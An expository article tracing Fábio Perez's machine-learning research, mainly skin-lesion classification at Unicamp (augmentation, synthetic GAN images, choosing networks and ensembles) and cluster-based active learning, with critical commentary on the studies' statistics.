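# Fábio Perez: from computer vision research at Unicamp to AE Studio

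## Perez's career and the melanoma research group at Unicamp

Fábio Perez is a Brazilian machine-learning researcher. In 2018 and 2019, at the University of Campinas (Unicamp) in São Paulo state, Perez worked on software that recognises melanoma, a skin cancer, in close-up photographs. In November 2022, at the software company AE Studio, Perez co-wrote an early study of prompt injection, input that makes a language-model application follow someone else's instructions instead of its developer's.

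Little else about Perez is public. The outline below is based mostly on the affiliations listed on papers, which show where Perez was when a paper came out but not when a post began or ended.

- August 2018: Perez is at Unicamp's School of Electrical and Computing Engineering (FEEC) and belongs to its RECOD Lab. The evidence is Bissoto, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Deep-Learning Ensembles for Skin-Lesion Segmentation, Analysis, Classification*, a competition report in which Perez is the main author of the part on diagnosis.
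- September 2018: the affiliation is the same in Perez, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2018), *Data Augmentation for Skin Lesion Analysis*, which won a workshop's best paper award.
- December 2018: Perez, Lebret and Aberer (2018), in *Weakly Supervised Active Learning with Cluster Annotation*, list Perez under Unicamp, with a footnote about an internship during the work at EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne.
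- April 2019: Perez is still at FEEC and the RECOD Lab in Perez, Avila and Valle (2019), *Solo or Ensemble?*, a comparison of image-recognition networks.
- November 2022: Perez is at AE Studio.

More than three years separate the last Unicamp paper from the first one from AE Studio, and one paper from that gap may be his. *Print Defect Mapping with Semantic Segmentation* (Valente, Wada and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to mark streaks and colour bands on printed pages, and lists as a co-author "Fábio V. M. Perez" of Instituto de Pesquisas Eldorado, a Brazilian research institute. The work resembles the Unicamp research in using the same family of networks and having to cope with a shortage of labelled images. However, Unicamp's *Trabalhos completos em anais de congressos*, a list of the department's conference papers for 2019, credits *Solo or Ensemble?* to "PEREZ, Fabio Luis",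 which does not match the initials V. M. Either Unicamp's list has a clerical error or these are two people, and neither document settles which.

Whether Perez took a degree at Unicamp, and when, is undocumented. None of the papers mentions a degree, a dissertation or a supervisor for Perez. Unicamp's *Awards & Achievements* describes two of Perez's co-authors, Alceu Bissoto and Michel Fornaciali, as a master's and a doctoral student, but its entry for the 2018 award gives only the paper's title.

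### The RECOD Lab

The RECOD laboratory is much better documented than Perez. Its name stands for "REasoning for COmplex Data", according to *Eduardo Valle*, a short biography from CeMEAI. Valle and Sandra Avila are the two professors named on all of Perez's melanoma papers. Valle took a doctorate in computer science at the University of Cergy-Pontoise in 2008 and has taught at FEEC since 2010. Avila is at Unicamp's Institute of Computing.

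The group began working on skin lesions in early 2014, four years before Perez's first paper. Its early programs used a standard method of the time called a bag of visual words. The program counts how often certain typical small patches occur in an image, and a separate classifier works from the counts. In 2015 the group moved to deep learning, in which a many-layered network learns which visual features matter. The laboratory had limited resources. In *RECOD Titans at ISIC Challenge 2017*, Menegola, Tavares and colleagues (2017) wrote that it had half a dozen large-memory graphics processors for more than 60 students. They were glad that the competition fell in the Brazilian summer holidays, when fewer people wanted to use the processors.

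Campos and Pimentel (2023) stress the medical reason for the work in their review *Melanoma Cutâneo*: melanoma is aggressive and can spread to other organs, so finding it early does much to prevent deaths. Skin cancers of all kinds make up 33% of cancers in Brazil, according to Avila (2021) in *7 Years at the Vanguard of Skin Lesion Analysis*, a talk on the group's history. The researchers hoped to build a tool for ordinary clinics. Avila described it to the regional news site F3 Notícias as a mobile phone attached to a dermatoscope, the magnifying lens doctors use to examine skin. She said the system could give a quick answer in a local health post. The same article gives the accuracy of the team's software as 86%, but not the method used to measure it.

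### Too few pictures

A program of this kind has to be trained on photographs of moles whose diagnosis is known, and these are scarce. The surest way to diagnose a mole is to examine the removed tissue under a microscope, but many images in the public collections were labelled on weaker evidence, such as a follow-up visit, or with no follow-up at all. Other collections are closed, and Menegola and colleagues complained that a celebrated study of early 2017 had used 129,000 images, most of them unavailable to other researchers.

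The main public source of lesion images was the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which keeps an archive of them and runs the ISIC Challenge, an open competition in image analysis. The organisers released 2,000 training images for the 2017 edition, showing 374 melanomas, 254 seborrheic keratoses (harmless growths that can look alarming) and 1,372 ordinary moles. The Unicamp team added images from five more sources, some free, one sold commercially and one available only under a signed licence. After removing unsuitable images and duplicates, they had 9,640.

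That is still very little for these networks. A convolutional neural network (CNN) classifies an image by passing it through many layers of filters, which are small grids of numbers called weights. The program lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it, adds up the products, and moves to the next patch. This produces a map of where a pattern occurs. The first layers detect edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine those maps into textures and shapes. The last layer turns everything into one score per class. Training means running the network on a labelled image, measuring how far its scores are from the right answer, and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error, many thousands of times. Inception-v4, one of the networks the group used, has 55.8 million weights. Trained on only 374 melanomas, a network that large can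 fit the peculiarities of those photographs and learn little about melanoma.

Fine-tuning is the usual way round this. Researchers start with a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million everyday photographs in 1,000 categories. This network already has most of what it needs to describe edges, colours and textures. They replace its last layer, which has 1,000 outputs, with a new one that has one output per diagnosis. Then they continue the training on skin images in small steps, which adjusts the existing filters slightly and trains the new layer to use them.

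In an experiment published in 2017, Menegola and other members of the Unicamp group compared two ways to prepare a network for classifying melanoma. One network was first trained on ImageNet, whose photographs include dogs and furniture, and the other on photographs of the retina from a test for diabetic eye disease. ImageNet gave the better melanoma classifier. Perez and colleagues recount in *Solo or Ensemble?* that training on ImageNet, then on retinas, then on skin brought no further gain. The retina collection was much smaller, at about 35,000 images, so the comparison does not separate the effect of subject matter from that of quantity. This hardly matters for choosing a starting point in practice, because no medical collection of ImageNet's size was available.

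### Scoring a classifier

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is a poor measure of success when most images are not melanomas. In the 2017 training set, 1,626 of the 2,000 images were not melanomas, so a program that always answered "not melanoma" would be right 81.3% of the time but miss every melanoma. Researchers in this field mostly use the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It equals the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen melanoma a higher score than a randomly chosen non-melanoma lesion, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

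Suppose two models score three melanomas and three benign lesions, with these made-up results:

| Lesion | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Melanoma B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| Melanoma C | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| Benign D | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Benign E | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Benign F | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Three melanomas and three benign lesions make nine pairs. Model 1 scores the melanoma higher in eight of them, for an AUC of 8/9, or about 0.89. Its only error is scoring melanoma C at 0.4 and benign lesion D at 0.6. Model 2 also ranks eight pairs correctly, so it has the same AUC, but its error is on B and E.

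The AUC measures only how well a model ranks lesions. To use Model 1 in a clinic, somebody would have to choose a threshold score above which a patient goes to a specialist. At a threshold of 0.5, the model would catch melanomas A and B, miss C, and refer the patient with benign lesion D unnecessarily. A lower threshold would also catch C, and a much lower one would refer nearly everybody. The AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds and does not indicate which one to use.

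The last column of the table shows an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models, here by taking their mean. Every melanoma now scores at least 0.50 and every benign lesion at most 0.40, so all nine pairs are ranked correctly and the AUC is 1. Averaging helps here because the two models make different mistakes. If both had ranked C and D in the wrong order, their average would too. Real gains are much smaller than in this toy example, but Menegola and colleagues found that combining several models almost always beat the best single model.

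### Keeping the images apart

A model may have memorised the images it was trained on, so its score on them is a poor measure of how well it works. Researchers therefore divide their images into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the model's weights, the validation set to make decisions such as which network to use and when to stop training, and the test set to measure performance once, after all the decisions are made. The validation and test images need to be separate because if a team tries a hundred models and keeps the one with the highest validation score, that model is probably good, but its score is probably also inflated a bit by chance.

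The 2017 ISIC Challenge had 2,000 training, 150 validation and 600 test images. According to figures Avila presented, the Unicamp team's melanoma AUC was 95.1% on validation images it had set aside itself, 90.8% on the organisers' validation set and 87.4% on the test set. One likely cause of the drop is luck in choosing among more than a hundred models. Another is that the team's own validation images came from the same mix of sources as its training images, while the organisers' sets did not.

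The team found many duplicates and near-duplicates, both within the challenge images and between them and the ISIC archive. If one copy of a photograph is in the training set and another is in the validation set, the model can score well by remembering the image. There were enough duplicates to distort the team's internal scores, so the researchers wrote a procedure that kept all copies of an image in the same set. They also found a suspiciously large group of benign lesions, all from patients recorded as 15 years old, and their validation scores improved slightly when they removed it.

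Even with these precautions, the internal and official validation scores often disagreed. Across 48 of the team's models, the correlation between the two melanoma AUCs was only 0.58, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Training on all 9,640 images gave better internal scores, while a smaller selection of 7,544 gave better official scores for melanoma. The official set had only 150 images, so its scores were not obviously more trustworthy. The smaller selection left out a collection with many carcinomas, another kind of skin cancer, and labelling these "not melanoma" may have interfered with training. The selection may also just have happened to suit the official validation set. The team could not tell which, so its final entry combined three models trained on the full set with four trained on the smaller one, and used another small classifier to weigh their outputs.

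This entry took first place in melanoma classification, with 87.4% on the test images. Unicamp lists third place for the same competition because that was the team's rank for the whole lesion-classification task, which also covered seborrheic keratosis. The team came fifth in outlining the boundaries of lesions, which the group had never tried before.

Menegola and colleagues acknowledged that a win explains little. The competition had left them no time for significance tests, and they warned readers not to conclude that the ideas that failed were useless. They ranked the combination of larger datasets and deeper networks as the most helpful factor, followed by data augmentation. Augmentation means making altered copies of an image, for instance by flipping or cropping it, and the team used it both in training and when classifying new images.

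Valle, Avila and others in the group then ran the slower experiment that had not been possible during the competition, and circulated the results in late 2017. They took nine design choices with two options each, trained models for every combination and tested them on five datasets, for a total of 2,560 experiments. Avila reports that the amount of training data accounted for 46% of the variation in performance. Augmenting the images at test time was the next most important choice.

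## Enlarging a small set of skin images

The group's 2,560 experiments had tried only two options for each design choice, which was too coarse to show which kinds of image alteration help. To find out, Perez and colleagues compared 13 augmentation scenarios in 2018 on three networks (Inception-v4, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161). They trained every combination six times to even out the randomness of training, for a total of 234 trained networks. They started each network from ImageNet weights and fine-tuned it only on the 2,000 training images of the 2017 ISIC Challenge.

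Augmentation works because some changes to a picture don't change the diagnosis. A melanoma photographed upside down is still a melanoma, so a flipped copy can keep its label. Skin images can be altered in more of these ways than most photographs. Mirikharaji, Abhishek and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* that programs for everyday scenes usually avoid vertical flips and large rotations because such scenes have a top and a bottom.

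The program altered each image at random every time it came up in training, so the network rarely saw exactly the same picture twice. Eight of the scenarios used a single kind of alteration:

| Alteration | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Colour | Changes saturation, contrast and brightness by up to 30% |
| Colour with hue | Does the same and also shifts the hue slightly |
| Affine | Rotates by up to 90°, slants by up to 20° and rescales the area to between 80% and 120% |
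| Flips | Mirrors the image horizontally, vertically or both |
| Crops | Keeps a random piece with 40% to 100% of the area |
| Random erasing | Half the time, covers up to 30% of the image with noise |
| Elastic warping | Moves the points of a 4 × 4 grid by up to 10% of the image width and bends the picture to follow |
| Lesion mix | Pastes part of one lesion onto another |

The team invented lesion mix to imitate two lesions growing in the same place. The program cut out part of one lesion along its outline, matched its colours to a second lesion, blurred the edges and pasted it in. It labelled the result melanoma if either lesion was a melanoma.

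A ninth scenario, the "basic set", applied crops, affine changes, flips and colour changes that included hue, one after the other. Three more each added erasing, warping or lesion mix to the basic set, and the last used no augmentation.

Perez and colleagues then tested each network in three ways. They gave it the original test image, averaged its predictions over 64 randomly altered copies, or averaged them over 144 patches cut from the image at several resolutions. Averaging over altered copies is called test-time augmentation. It resembles an ensemble, except that all the predictions come from one network.

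The basic set gave the best result on all three networks, with a mean AUC of 0.854 for Inception-v4, 0.882 for ResNet and 0.879 for DenseNet. Adding erasing, warping or lesion mix to the basic set lowered the scores. Among the single alterations, the geometric ones (affine changes, crops and warping) helped most consistently. Colour changes were less reliable, and on ResNet they did worse than no augmentation with 144 crops. Random erasing helped two networks a little and hurt ResNet.

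Lesion mix did worse than the other augmentations. The researchers presume that the pasted images failed to preserve the relevant features of either lesion. The labelling rule may also have contributed, since an image was labelled melanoma even if it contained only a small, benign-looking piece of one.

Averaging predictions over several versions of an image at test time worked better than using only the original in every scenario, even when the network had trained on unaltered images. On ResNet and DenseNet, 64 altered copies did about as well as 144 crops, with less than half the computation.

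### Copies against new pictures

Perez and colleagues also trained the networks on random subsets of 1,500, 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 images. With 500 images or more, the basic set improved the AUC noticeably when they used it in both training and testing. Using it only in training improved results little or not at all at those sizes, and made them worse with fewer than 500 images.

Inception-v4 did better with 500 augmented images than with 2,000 unaugmented ones. ResNet and DenseNet needed 1,000 augmented images to do the same. The researchers concluded that augmentation can sometimes be more effective than adding new data.

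I would not lean on that comparison too heavily.

 

The augmented networks averaged their predictions over 64 copies of each test image, while the unaugmented ones apparently saw each image once. Since augmentation in training did little by itself, much of the gain probably came from the averaging, and the networks trained on 2,000 unaltered images could have averaged over 144 crops too. The experiment stopped at 2,000 images from a single collection, so it shows little about how much thousands of images from other hospitals would help. Perez and colleagues acknowledge that a network can benefit from both augmentation and more data.

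The researchers also compared their results with the 2017 competition, where the three best melanoma entries scored 0.874, 0.870 and 0.868 using 9,640, 9,600 and 3,444 training images. ResNet and DenseNet beat all three with 2,000 images. This is more impressive than it looks because the new scores are averages over six runs of single networks, whereas the winning entry was an ensemble. The basic set also had the highest AUC on the validation images, so the researchers could have picked it without looking at the test results.

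However, the 2017 entrants had to submit their predictions without seeing the test labels. Perez and colleagues had the labels, and 0.882 is the highest of about a hundred test scores across all scenarios, networks and testing methods. It beats the winner by only 0.008, while the standard error of an AUC near 0.88 is about 0.02 because the test set contains only 117 melanomas. Both were tested on the same images, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than that standard error suggests, but the paper has no significance test. Inception-v4, which the group had used in 2017, scored below the winner.

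A safer reading is that one well-augmented network roughly matched an ensemble trained on almost five times as many images. Bissoto and colleagues call the performance "similar" in the team's report on the 2018 competition.

The paper won the best paper award at the ISIC Skin Image Analysis Workshop, according to Unicamp. The workshop was part of MICCAI 2018, a medical image computing conference held in Granada, Spain. Perez and his colleagues published their code so other groups could repeat the experiments.

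### Drawing lesions that never existed

At the same workshop, the group presented a more ambitious method, which was to generate new images with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real photographs. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce more convincing images for them to be classified as real.

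In *Skin Lesion Synthesis with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Bissoto, Perez and colleagues (2019) gave the generator a map of the lesion instead of the random numbers that many GANs start from. This "semantic map" labels each pixel as, for example, healthy skin, plain lesion or one of five features that help doctors recognise malignancy, such as streaks and globules. A second map, the "instance map", divides the picture into small patches of similar pixels. The generator, adapted from an existing system, pix2pixHD, turned the maps into images of 1,024 × 512 pixels. Three discriminators checked each image at full, half and quarter size to catch errors in fine detail and overall shape.

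The researchers compared these images with those from PGAN, a generator that starts from random numbers and a diagnosis. PGAN's images were sharp, but their features lacked the arrangement found in real lesions.

To find out whether the images were useful, they trained Inception-v4 on various mixtures and tested it on 900 real images from a teaching atlas, 270 of them melanomas. They trained it ten times on each mixture:

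| Training images | Number | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 2,346 | 83.4% |
| Synthetic, from both maps | 2,346 | 82.0% |
| Synthetic, from the semantic map only | 2,346 | 78.1% |
| PGAN | 2,346 | 73.3% |
| Real + both maps | 4,692 | 82.8% |
| Real + semantic map only | 4,692 | 82.6% |
| Real + PGAN | 4,692 | 83.7% |
| Real + twice as many PGAN | 7,038 | 83.6% |
| Real + both maps + PGAN | 7,038 | 84.7% |

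Synthetic images made from both maps contained diagnostic information, since they could almost replace the real ones. This is less surprising given that the generator was trained on the same 2,346 photographs.

Adding synthetic images to real ones was less successful. The map-based images lowered the score and PGAN's barely changed it, but adding both raised it by 1.3 points (p = 0.0025 in a paired test). Doubling the PGAN images had no such effect, so the researchers credited the variety that the map-based images added. This does not explain why the map-based images lowered the score when used without PGAN's.

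PGAN was trained on about 16,500 real photographs, counting any overlap between collections, while the classifier in the first row had only 2,346. Some of the improvement may also come from these extra photographs, which reached the classifier indirectly through PGAN's synthetic images. The natural check would have been to train a classifier directly on those photographs, but the study does not include it.

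Three of the four researchers, Bissoto, Valle and Avila, later returned to the question without Perez in *GAN-Based Data Augmentation and Anonymization for Skin-Lesion Analysis* (2021). They had set out to get the most from synthetic images, but in early trials any improvement seemed random. They then examined 18 studies, including their own from 2018. Some had given the augmented model access to more data than the baseline, tuned it more carefully, used a weakly trained baseline or ignored variation between runs.

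Their new experiment used 14,805 real training images, four kinds of GAN, several proportions of synthetic images and ten runs of each set-up. On images taken through a dermatoscope, synthetic data brought no significant advantage, and results tended to get worse as the researchers added more of it. Synthetic data improved the results of most set-ups on one collection of ordinary clinical photographs, which look quite different from the training images. Results on a second clinical collection did not confirm this.

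One of the dermoscopic test sets was a cleaned version of the teaching atlas on which the earlier study found its 1.3-point gain. The new training set was six times larger, so synthetic images might have had less to add. But with one of the four GANs, the researchers also tried fractions of that set, down to one sixteenth, and still found no gain on dermoscopic images. I think the 2021 result is the better guide.

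### The 2018 competition

The team could try both ideas in the ISIC Challenge 2018, where Perez was the main author of the diagnosis part. Entrants had to assign each image to one of seven diagnoses, after training on 10,015 official images and any others they could find. The organisers scored entries by balanced accuracy (Codella, Rotemberg and colleagues, 2019, *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection 2018*), which is the share of images a program gets right within each diagnosis, averaged over the seven. A program that labelled every image an ordinary mole would score one seventh, or 0.143, however common moles were.

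Perez's part of the team used the three networks from the augmentation study, altered the training images with the basic set of augmentations, and averaged predictions over 128 copies of each test image. It submitted three entries, one of which used only the official images. The other two used a collection of 30,324 real images, plus one synthetic image for each real one in the training data.

The scores and ranks below come from the team's report. The remaining columns come from ISIC's *Results announcement*, where an organiser posted preliminary figures.

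| Entry | Score | Rank of 141 | Melanomas recognised | Actinic keratoses recognised | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 networks, official images only | 0.803 | 9th | 60.8% | 86.0% | 0.974 |
| 43 networks, with extra data | 0.732 | 32nd | 62.0% | 55.8% | 0.952 |
| 8 networks, with extra and synthetic data | 0.725 | 39th | 55.0% | 62.8% | 0.972 |

The winning entry scored 0.885. All three of the team's entries used the basic set, so the results show that a good score was possible with it, but not how much it contributed. They also don't show the effect of the synthetic images alone, because the team never used them without the extra real ones.

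Tripling the real data coincided with a lower score, which is odd given the group's earlier finding that the amount of data matters most. The detailed figures help explain the lower score. The 8-network entry had almost the same mean AUC as the best entry, so it ranked lesions about equally well. It lost points when it had to give a single diagnosis, and it predicted "ordinary mole" too often.

Rare diagnoses also had a large influence on the scores. The percentages for actinic keratosis, a rough patch caused by sun damage, are consistent with a test set containing 43 examples. The entry with 43 networks recognised 13 fewer of them than the best entry, which accounts for about 4 of the 7 points between their scores. In their report, Bissoto and colleagues had feared that confusion among very small classes, such as actinic and benign keratosis, would make the evaluation noisy.

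The group's best entry is ninth in the organisers' list, but the eight entries above it come from only five teams, which is consistent with the sixth place the group reports. ISIC ranks one entry per team on its official leaderboard for outlining lesions, where the group is 36th of 66 teams with an entry that was 56th of 112 submissions.

### Synthetic lesions since 2021

Newer generators produce better pictures, and two recent studies report gains from them. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Skin Synthesis via Lesion-Focused Vector Autoregression Model*, used a system that builds an image from coarse to fine, guided by the type of lesion and measurements of its shape and texture. They used the 10,015 training images from the 2018 Challenge. A classifier for the seven diagnoses reached a balanced accuracy of 0.692. Showing it the rare diagnoses more often raised this to 0.715,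 and using synthetic images to bring each diagnosis to 500 examples raised it to 0.771. The higher score with synthetic images suggests that they did more than correct the imbalance between diagnoses. But the researchers don't report how much these figures varied between runs, and the 2021 review had identified such variation as a problem.

In *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2026) added 6,500 synthetic melanomas to about 20,000 real images, 2% of them melanomas. The AUC rose from 0.925 to 0.945. The researchers acknowledge that the test set, with 40 melanomas, was too small for a meaningful significance test.

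Their other figures, accuracy and the F1 score, are less encouraging. The F1 score combines the share of melanomas caught with the share of melanoma predictions that were correct. Together, the two figures imply that the classifier trained only on real images caught about 30 of the 40 melanomas, while the one trained with synthetic images caught about 6. The second classifier raised almost no false alarms, and it would catch more melanomas with a lower threshold.

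The synthetic images were convincing. Two dermatologists who co-wrote the study tried to tell 100 synthetic melanomas from 100 real ones and were right 66.5% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

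## Choosing networks and reducing the work of labelling

A team with a fixed set of skin images can also look for a better network, and by 2018 there were many to try. The best entries in the first two ISIC Challenges mostly used two families, ResNet and Inception, but the leading teams in 2018 used at least half a dozen. Training and tuning every candidate takes a lot of time and computation, so researchers wanted a way to pick a good one in advance.

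A simple way to choose a network is to take the one with the highest accuracy on ImageNet. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested this approach in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* by fine-tuning 16 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%, on 12 other image collections. These included food, cars, pets and flowers, but none was medical. ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with average accuracy on the new tasks.

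In *Solo or Ensemble?* (2019), Perez and colleagues repeated the test for melanoma. They pooled the 2,750 images of the 2017 ISIC Challenge and split them at random into 1,750 for training, 500 for validation and 500 for testing. They made five such splits to see how much the results depended on the split. On each one they fine-tuned each of nine networks three times, for a total of 135 models. The repeats measured the effect of chance, since the new last layer starts from random weights and the program shuffles and alters the training images at random. The alterations followed the best recipe from the 2018 augmentation study.

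Eight of the networks were strong, with ImageNet accuracies between 77.6% and 82.7%. The ninth, MobileNetV2, is a small network for phones, with 3.5 million weights and an accuracy of 71.8%.

The researchers used rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on two measures. It is 1 if the orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. ImageNet accuracy had significant rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.50 with most measures of melanoma performance. When the researchers removed MobileNetV2, all of these correlations became insignificant and half were negative.

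An invented example with six networks shows how this can happen:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Melanoma AUC |
|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 0.82 |
| B | 78% | 0.87 |
| C | 79% | 0.90 |
| D | 80% | 0.88 |
| E | 81% | 0.86 |
| F | 82% | 0.89 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.43, but it drops to exactly 0 without network A, which comes last in both. ImageNet scores therefore would not help someone choose among the other five networks.

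### How far the disagreement goes

Perez and his co-authors wrote that they were disappointed, because confirming the earlier result would have given them a safe way to choose networks. But the gap between 0.96 and 0.50 exaggerates the disagreement. Kornblith and colleagues averaged each network's results over 12 tasks, which reduces the effect of any one task's peculiarities, while the melanoma study correlated single training runs on one task. The accuracies that Kornblith and colleagues list for each dataset give a rank correlation of about 0.95 on CIFAR-100, a set of small everyday pictures, but only about 0.58 on photographs of cars.

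The melanoma study also compared few networks. Its 135 results include only nine different values of ImageNet accuracy, and the eight strong networks are within about five percentage points of one another. The study could easily have missed a modest advantage for networks that do better on ImageNet.

The results were noisy enough to hide it. A test set of 500 of these images contains about 95 melanomas, so a few difficult ones can noticeably change the AUC. The researchers subtracted each split's average before computing the correlations, which corrects for some test sets being harder than others, but not for a split that happens to suit one network or for a lucky training run. They concluded that the choice of split and random chance together outweighed every network characteristic they examined, including size and date of publication.

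On slides for a 2019 workshop, Perez and colleagues compared their design with the earlier one by Kornblith and colleagues. Perez's group had repeated its training runs and used several splits, which Kornblith's group had not. But Perez's group had only one small dataset and used standard training settings, whereas Kornblith's group had tuned the settings for each network.

The lack of tuning may have affected the results. All nine networks began with the same learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The researchers gave each network as many images per step as the processor's memory allowed, which was 128 for MobileNetV2 but only 8 for PNASNet, the best of the nine on ImageNet. The best learning rate usually depends on the number of images per step, so PNASNet may have been at a disadvantage. The researchers defended their choice as normal practice, which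 is fair if the aim is to show what a team with one processor should expect.

They also downloaded networks that other groups had trained on ImageNet in different ways. Kornblith and colleagues had found that these differences matter greatly when the filters stay frozen and only a new classifier learns the task. In that case, the correlation was 0.37 with downloaded networks and 0.99 with networks they had trained the same way. The effects were much smaller with fine-tuning, the method used for melanoma. *Solo or Ensemble?* mistakenly gives 0.37 as the result for networks trained from random weights, which was 0.55. This error does not affect the melanoma results.

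### Picking members for an ensemble

A team can combine several networks if no single one is a safe choice. Each split had 27 trained models, and Perez and colleagues built ensembles of every size from 1 to 27. They added models either in order of validation AUC, highest first, or in random order, and repeated the random version ten times.

Choosing networks by validation score gave slightly better and steadier results than choosing them at random, mainly in small ensembles. Random choice was surprisingly competitive once an ensemble had enough members. It also requires less training, because a team has to train only five models for a random ensemble of five, rather than all 27 to rank them first.

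The results varied less as the ensembles grew. The researchers noted that this was partly inevitable, because there were only 27 models to draw from, so large ensembles shared most of their members and ensembles of 27 were identical. They also reported AUCs comparable to the 2017 winning score, although their test images were not the ones used in the competition.

Validation AUC predicted test performance much better than validation loss, which measures the error that training is meant to reduce. AUC is therefore the better measure for deciding when to stop training a single model.

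### Later tests

Other researchers were reaching similar conclusions about medical images. In *Transfusion* (2019), a study of retina photographs and chest X-rays, small networks did about as well as standard ones despite performing much worse on ImageNet.

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, addressed both main weaknesses of the 2019 melanoma study. They tuned 19 networks extensively and, for melanoma, used 46,372 training images and 11,592 evaluation images, about 1,000 of them melanomas. Among networks with more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and melanoma AUC was 0.44, but the gain was tiny. With both measures on a scale of 0 to 100, each extra point on ImageNet went with 0.05 points of AUC, so a network ten points better on ImageNet would gain about half a point.

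This largely supports Perez's practical advice, and one of the researchers co-authored the original claim. Networks that do better on ImageNet may have a real advantage on melanoma, but it is too small to help choose between good candidates. The trend was stronger when Fang and colleagues measured accuracy instead of AUC, so the result depends partly on the measure. They also note that the two best entries in the competition that supplied the images were ensembles.

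Valle, Avila and their Unicamp colleagues Chaves and Bissoto then looked for a better shortcut for choosing a network. In *The Performance of Transferability Metrics does not Translate to Medical Tasks* (2023), they tested seven formulas that estimate how well a network will do on a new task before it is fine-tuned. Most of the formulas measure how well the network's existing features separate the new classes. To check the estimates, the researchers fine-tuned ten networks on three medical tasks, using 75 combinations of settings for each pairing of network and task, or 2,250 models in all.

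On skin lesions, the rank correlations between the seven estimates and the actual results ran from −0.29 to 0.33. A formula that did well on brain scans could do badly on skin. Chaves and colleagues advised practitioners not to rely on these formulas yet.

The problem remains unsolved. In *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (2026), Claßen, Sourget and colleagues used similar formulas to choose which collection a network should train on before fine-tuning. When they drew random subsets from the same medical collections, keeping the proportions of the diagnoses fixed, even small changes altered the rankings. Overall, the formulas agreed poorly with the results of actual fine-tuning.

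### Labelling images in groups

All these studies start with labelled images. During the internship at EPFL in 2018, Perez worked on reducing the effort of labelling. In *Cluster-Based Active Learning*, Perez, Lebret and Aberer (2018) proposed that an expert label whole groups of similar images at once. The study is also titled *Weakly Supervised Active Learning with Cluster Annotation*.

Active learning is a method in which the program chooses which images an expert should label next. It usually picks those it is least sure about, since a label for an image it already recognises adds little. The new method combined this with group labelling. In its most successful version, a round goes as follows:

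1. The network gives each unlabelled image a probability for every class. The program measures uncertainty by the entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each class and the sum runs over all the classes. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely.
2. The expert labels the most uncertain images one by one.
3. The network describes each remaining image with 512 numbers, taken from just before its last layer. A standard algorithm, k-means, sorts the images into clusters with similar numbers. It assigns each image to the nearest of a set of centres, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats.
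4. The expert looks over each cluster. If nearly all its images belong to one class, the expert gives the whole cluster that label, and otherwise leaves it unlabelled.
5. The program resets the network to its ImageNet weights and fine-tunes it on everything with a label.
6. The images labelled in clusters return to the unlabelled pool, because some of their labels are wrong. Those labelled one by one keep their labels, and the next round begins.

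The paper's pseudocode resets the network before labelling instead of after. Followed literally, it would leave the last layer untrained when the program computes uncertainty scores from that layer's probabilities, so the scores presumably come from the previous round's network.

The researchers tested the method on two image collections with ten classes each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of everyday things such as birds, and EuroSAT has 21,600 training images of land use, taken by satellite. They ran every experiment five times with ResNet-18, a small member of the ResNet family.

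Labelling clusters raised accuracy much faster than labelling single images, but on its own it stopped helping after some rounds. Combining the two methods worked best. The order mattered slightly, with better results when the expert labelled the uncertain images first. Those images are the most likely to end up in the wrong cluster, so removing them left cleaner clusters.

The network reached 95.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 97.3% on EuroSAT when trained with labels for every image. Perez and colleagues report similar accuracy after 9,000 labelling actions on CIFAR-10 instead of 50,000 (82% fewer), and after 2,800 on EuroSAT instead of 21,600 (87% fewer).

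### What a labelling action costs

These experiments used a program in place of a human expert. The program already had the correct labels, and it accepted a cluster whenever at least 80% of its images belonged to the same class. A real expert would have to judge this by eye, and would sometimes accept a bad cluster or reject a good one.

The savings also depend on counting a cluster as one action, the same as a single image, although clusters averaged 50 to 100 images. The researchers argue that an expert can skim a cluster quickly and that the work is similar, but they did not time anyone doing it.

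Suppose a cluster takes as much work as five single images. The combined method used 500 clusters and 500 single images per round on CIFAR-10. The paper does not say which version of the method needed 9,000 actions, but if it was the combined one, they came from nine rounds, with 4,500 clusters and 4,500 single images. The cost becomes:

4,500 × 5 + 4,500 = 27,000 actions

The saving falls from 82% to 46%. It disappears when a cluster takes about ten times as much work to label as a single image. Under the same assumptions, the saving for EuroSAT is 61%.

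Five may be too low, because the cluster-labelled images return to the pool after each round and the expert has to look through nearly the whole collection again. Over nine rounds on CIFAR-10, the clusters would contain about 427,500 images, counting repeats. The method could still save a lot of time, since people can spot an odd picture in a grid much faster than they can label each one, but only a trial with real experts would show how much.

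The headline savings compare the method with labelling everything. Ordinary active learning also saves work, so the savings do not all come from the clusters. The paper gives no corresponding total for ordinary active learning.

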